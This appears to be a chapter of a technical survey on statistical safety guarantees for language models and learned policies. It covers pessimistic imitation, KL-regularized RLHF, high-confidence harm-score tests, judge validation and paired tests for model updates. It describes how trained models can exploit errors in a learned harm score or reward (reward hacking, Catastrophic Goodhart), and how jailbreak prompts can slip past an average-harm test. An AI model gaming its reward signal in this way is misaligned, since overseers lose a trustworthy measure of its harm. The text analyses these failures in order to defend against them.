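Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply pessimism to imitation. Their imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person it imitates assigns to it, and defers to that person the rest of the time. If, under the plausible models, a clinician gives B to between 15% and 25% of patients and A to the rest, the imitator gives B 15% of the time, gives A 75% of the time, and defers to the clinician the remaining 10%.

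They tested it on a simulated travel agent whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop suiting them. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

They also prove that events that are extremely unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, whether or not anyone has named those events. But the bound is too weak to be useful for ordinary risks. Suppose there are two actions, the true model of the person starts with a probability of 1%, and the user accepts a 5% risk that the imitator stops considering that model. Even for a single decision, the bound then gives no information unless the event's probability when the person acts is below about 10⁻¹⁴⁷⁰⁰.

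Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this imitator to fix the problem of imperfect copies. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a policy that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. With a cap of 2, the clinic's policy could give B to at most 30% of patients, which is no more than twice the clinician's true rate, wherever that rate falls in the plausible range. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model.

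Other work concentrates on irreparable harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) introduced the model that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues build on, in which the only goal is to avoid such harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks too unfamiliar. Abstaining works only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for a patient with sepsis.

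## Language models: testing a harm score learned from human judgments

Whether a language model's answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, unlike a patient's bleed, which a log can record as a fact. People can't judge every answer, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments and use its score as the measure of harm.

### From imitation to optimization

Developers usually build a chatbot in three steps. First, they train a model to imitate text, ending with example answers to instructions. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the imitator to maximize

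(average score) − β × (KL divergence from the imitator)

The KL term is there because models trained on the score alone tend to get worse and can end up writing nonsense.

This is policy improvement with one-step episodes. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the imitator is the baseline. Unlike the clinic, developers know the imitator's probabilities. They can also try the new model on test prompts before any user sees it, so they don't need importance weights.

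Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the ideal solution as a Bayesian update, with the imitator as the prior and the score as the evidence. The new model multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales. This can make a very rare answer common. Suppose β is 0.1 and one answer scores two points higher than all the others. Even if the imitator gives that answer only once in 100 million tries, it will make up more than 80% of the new model's answers.

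### Adding a safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, adds a Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF, a 2023 method in which people judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. Safe RLHF learns a helpfulness score and a harm score C from these judgments. It then trains the model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score at or below zero, but doesn't check whether the finished model meets that limit.

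Chittepu and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Set some prompts aside for the test.
2. On the remaining prompts, train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score, plus K standard deviations, at or below a limit τ (tau).
3. Have the trained model answer the m test prompts, and compute the upper bound U = C̄ + t × s/√m, where C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the harm scores.
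4. If U is at most τ, return the model. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

(As printed, their pseudocode compares U with zero whatever τ is, which would be too lenient for a negative τ. Their definition of safety does include τ.)

With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, t/√m is about 0.02, so the average only has to be 2% of a standard deviation below the limit to pass the test. In training, K is four times the corresponding term for a training batch plus twice the term for the test set, which comes to about 0.5 for a batch of 128 answers. Training therefore targets a margin about 25 times as large as the test requires.

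By the theorem, the algorithm returns a model whose true average harm score is above τ with probability at most δ. The proof is similar to those for the earlier safety tests and again assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is nearly true for 4,000 scores unless a few are extreme. If the scores have known limits, Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption.

### Results on three small models

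Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B, open models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran repeated trials only on the smallest. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 resampled training prompts, every candidate passed the safety test and was also safe on a large held-out data set. Even if the trials were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Because every candidate was safe, the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

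For LLaMa3.2-3B, they trained only one model with each method at each of five limits. The new method met all five (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. They report no pass rate for Qwen2.5-3B.

According to the learned harm score, 97–99% of answers from the new method's models were safe. For 100 test prompts, Chittepu and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which of two answers was less harmful.

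| New method compared with | Model | New method less harmful | Tie | New method more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | LLaMa3.2-3B | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| Imitator | Qwen2.5-3B | 81 | 8 | 11 |
| Safe RLHF | LLaMa3.2-3B | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Safe RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The improvement over the imitator is large. The advantage over Safe RLHF is less certain, because a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time even if the two LLaMa models were equally harmless. The new method did somewhat better on helpfulness. With LLaMa3.2-3B, it beat Safe RLHF on 55 prompts and lost on 30.

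### What the test certifies

The theorem applies to the average of a learned harm score, but a score of zero has no fixed meaning. The score is trained only on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. A model with an average of −5 would pass before that change and fail after it. Safe RLHF trains its harm score with extra terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

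A bigger problem is that the score is sometimes wrong. Training favors answers with low harm scores, and these may include harmful answers that were scored incorrectly. Testing on held-out prompts protects against a model that did well on its training prompts by luck, but not against one that has learned to exploit errors in the score, because the test uses the same score to grade the new answers.

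The theorem also assumes that users will send prompts like those in the data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose a model's answers score −5 on ordinary prompts and +10 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. If 2% of the test prompts are jailbreaks, the model passes with an average of −4.7, but someone who sends only jailbreaks gets a harmful answer every time.

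### Checking the score against people

People can label a small sample of answers to find out how often an automatic judge is wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such a sample to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers it flags. If a share α of all answers is harmful, the judge will flag a share of

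FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The user sets α to the highest acceptable harm rate, and the test then lowers the resulting threshold to allow for errors in the estimates.

For example, suppose the limit is a 5% harm rate and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 4% of harmless ones. It would flag 8.3% of answers from a model at the limit. If people have labeled 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, and the judge has graded another 10,000, the threshold for passing at 95% confidence drops to about 7.2% of answers flagged, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 3.7%. A test on the 1,000 human labels alone would pass a model with a harm rate of up to 3.9%, so this judge doesn't help. If it flagged only 1% of harmless answers, the test with the judge would pass a model with a harm rate of up to 4.2%, and the judge would be worth using.

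Feng and colleagues derive the general conditions under which a judge helps, and their experiments on three data sets, including Safe RLHF's, agreed with the theory. For a newly trained model, people need to label that model's answers, because the judge's error rates could be much lower on the imitator's answers than on the new model's, especially if training has exploited the judge's mistakes.

### Testing the difference between two models

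Chittepu and colleagues compare the new model with a fixed limit, not with the imitator. If the imitator's average harm score is −6 and the new model's is −1, the new model passes although it is more harmful by that measure. To compare the two directly, one can have both models answer every test prompt and compute

dᵢ = C(xᵢ, new model's answer) − C(xᵢ, imitator's answer)

The algorithm then returns the new model only if

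d̄ + t × s_d/√m ≤ 0

where d̄ and s_d are the average and standard deviation of the differences. By the same proof, the chance of returning a model with a higher true average harm score than the imitator's is at most δ. Anything added to the score cancels out, even if it varies from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero no longer matters.

This change also removes the need to assume that No Solution Found is safe. Chittepu and colleagues define that output as safe and leave the next step to the user, who may go back to the original model. But that model may exceed the harm limit. In their comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged the imitator more harmful than the new model on more than 80 of 100 prompts. With the difference test, keeping the imitator is always safe because the test measures harm relative to the imitator.

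The imitator can still be a poor standard. In these experiments, it learned from example answers in Alpaca, a public data set that a larger language model had generated, so it imitated people only indirectly.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more precise. Suppose a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. On 4,000 prompts, the imitator gives 400 harmful answers. The new model gives harmless answers to 70 of those 400 prompts but harmful answers to 40 others, for a total of 370. If we treat the two rates as independent, the 95% upper bound on the change in the harm rate is a rise of 0.3 percentage points, so the new model fails. Using the differences on each prompt changes the bound to a fall of 0.3 points, and the new model passes.

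Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that prompts on which two models agree add nothing to a paired test of the two. They estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when one model is a compressed version of the other. Unlike a safety test, their test flags a new model only if it is significantly worse, so a model it doesn't flag may still be worse.

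### Guarantees for updates

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, require evidence that the new model is better. They count the questions that only the new model answers correctly (b) and those that only the old model answers correctly (c). If the new model is no better, each of these questions favors it with probability at most one half. They therefore accept it only if the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c fair coin flips is at most 5%.

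This calculation is exact, whereas a normal approximation can be too lenient when the models rarely disagree. For example, if the models disagree three times and all three disagreements favor the new model, a test using the approximation would accept the new model. But this result would occur one time in eight even if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model.

Often the old model is in use because it scored best among several candidates on the same questions used to test the new model. Part of its score is then probably luck, which tends to make the new model's gain look smaller, though luck in a score is normally a reason to use new questions. Chen and Li prove that with reused questions, the risk of accepting an update that is no better than the old model stays at or below 5%, provided the questions are independent and the developers fix their training recipes before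 seeing the scores. The guarantee covers one update, so the risk can still add up over a series, as it did with Daedalus.

In an experiment on classifying bank customers' messages, Chen and Li designed 24 updates to improve the model and 24 to damage it. Their test accepted 22 of the helpful updates and none of the damaging ones. Accepting every update would have lowered average accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. They measured accuracy, but the same test could compare harm if outputs were scored as harmless or harmful instead of correct or incorrect.

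A model can improve on average while getting much worse on some prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (*Beyond Average Safety*, 2026) limit how often this happens. They take 5,000 prompts with known safe answers and measure how far each answer's probability has fallen from its value under the original model. At most 5% of the answers may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability. Training can't optimize a count of violations directly, so they replace it with a penalty that is never smaller than the count. In their main experiments, a fall of 0.1 in an answer's log-probability counts as one violation, and a fall of 1 counts as ten.

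They tested the method on three models with fine-tuning data that was half harmful, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier defenses. However, the limit applies to the training examples, and the algorithm estimates violations from small batches. It gives no confidence bound for new prompts, though a developer could add a held-out test. It also measures the probability of a stored safe answer, not the harm in the answers the model writes.

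### When staying close to the imitator helps

The KL penalty is supposed to protect against errors in the score. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true improvement, using a different measure of distance. They assume that the score has a correlation r with the true reward on the baseline's own behavior, which for a chatbot means the imitator's answers. Then

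true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the imitator. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the ratio of the new model's probability to the imitator's, averaged over the new model's outputs, minus 1.

The proof splits the score into r times the true reward and a remaining error, whose standard deviation on the imitator's answers is √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting the largest possible increase in the error from the score gain therefore leaves a lower bound on r times the true gain. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a score gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of about 0.38, but a score gain of 0.5 guarantees none. With the harm score's sign reversed, the same formula gives a lower bound on the reduction in true harm.

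A developer could estimate r by having people label a sample of the imitator's answers. But the bound uses the exact values of r and χ², so a high-confidence guarantee would also have to account for errors in estimating them.

The KL divergence can be small even when χ² is large. Suppose one in a million of the imitator's answers is of average quality but scores 1,000 points too high. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time has an average score 10 points higher, though its answers are no better on average. Its KL divergence is about 0.08, but its χ² is about 100. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, r is about 0.71 and the lower bound on the true gain is zero, which equals the actual gain.

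Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. If the score's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies can reach arbitrarily high scores under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty makes the best policies more useful. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, but future ones might not be.

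The χ² bound is useful only for small changes. A KL divergence of 10, the budget in one of the Mixtral experiments described earlier, implies a χ² of at least 22,000. Even with r = 0.99, the score would have to rise by about 21 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also give cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound. A method that truly maximizes the bound still can't do worse than the baseline, as in Petrik and colleagues' proof.

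The idea was tested in several simulated problems with a flawed score. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| | Chatbot | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | 16.94 | −47.6 | −11.17 |

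In the insulin problem, the score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the baseline by giving slightly less insulin at each dose, but the patient's blood sugar would gradually move far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy reaches prevents this, while a penalty on actions alone does not. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they would differ in a long conversation.

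Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty size that gave the best true reward, so these results show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve. A developer couldn't choose the penalty this way, because they can't observe the true reward. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough training could exploit it too.

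The bound also compares the new model with the imitator, not with the people it imitates, so it doesn't solve the problem of imperfect copies. In Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over the trained model's in 85% of comparisons with a KL budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20.

Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the empty messages less frequent, even though the KL divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence over a conversation. A cap on the probability ratio, as in Prinster and colleagues' method, would be stricter if it applied to whole conversations.
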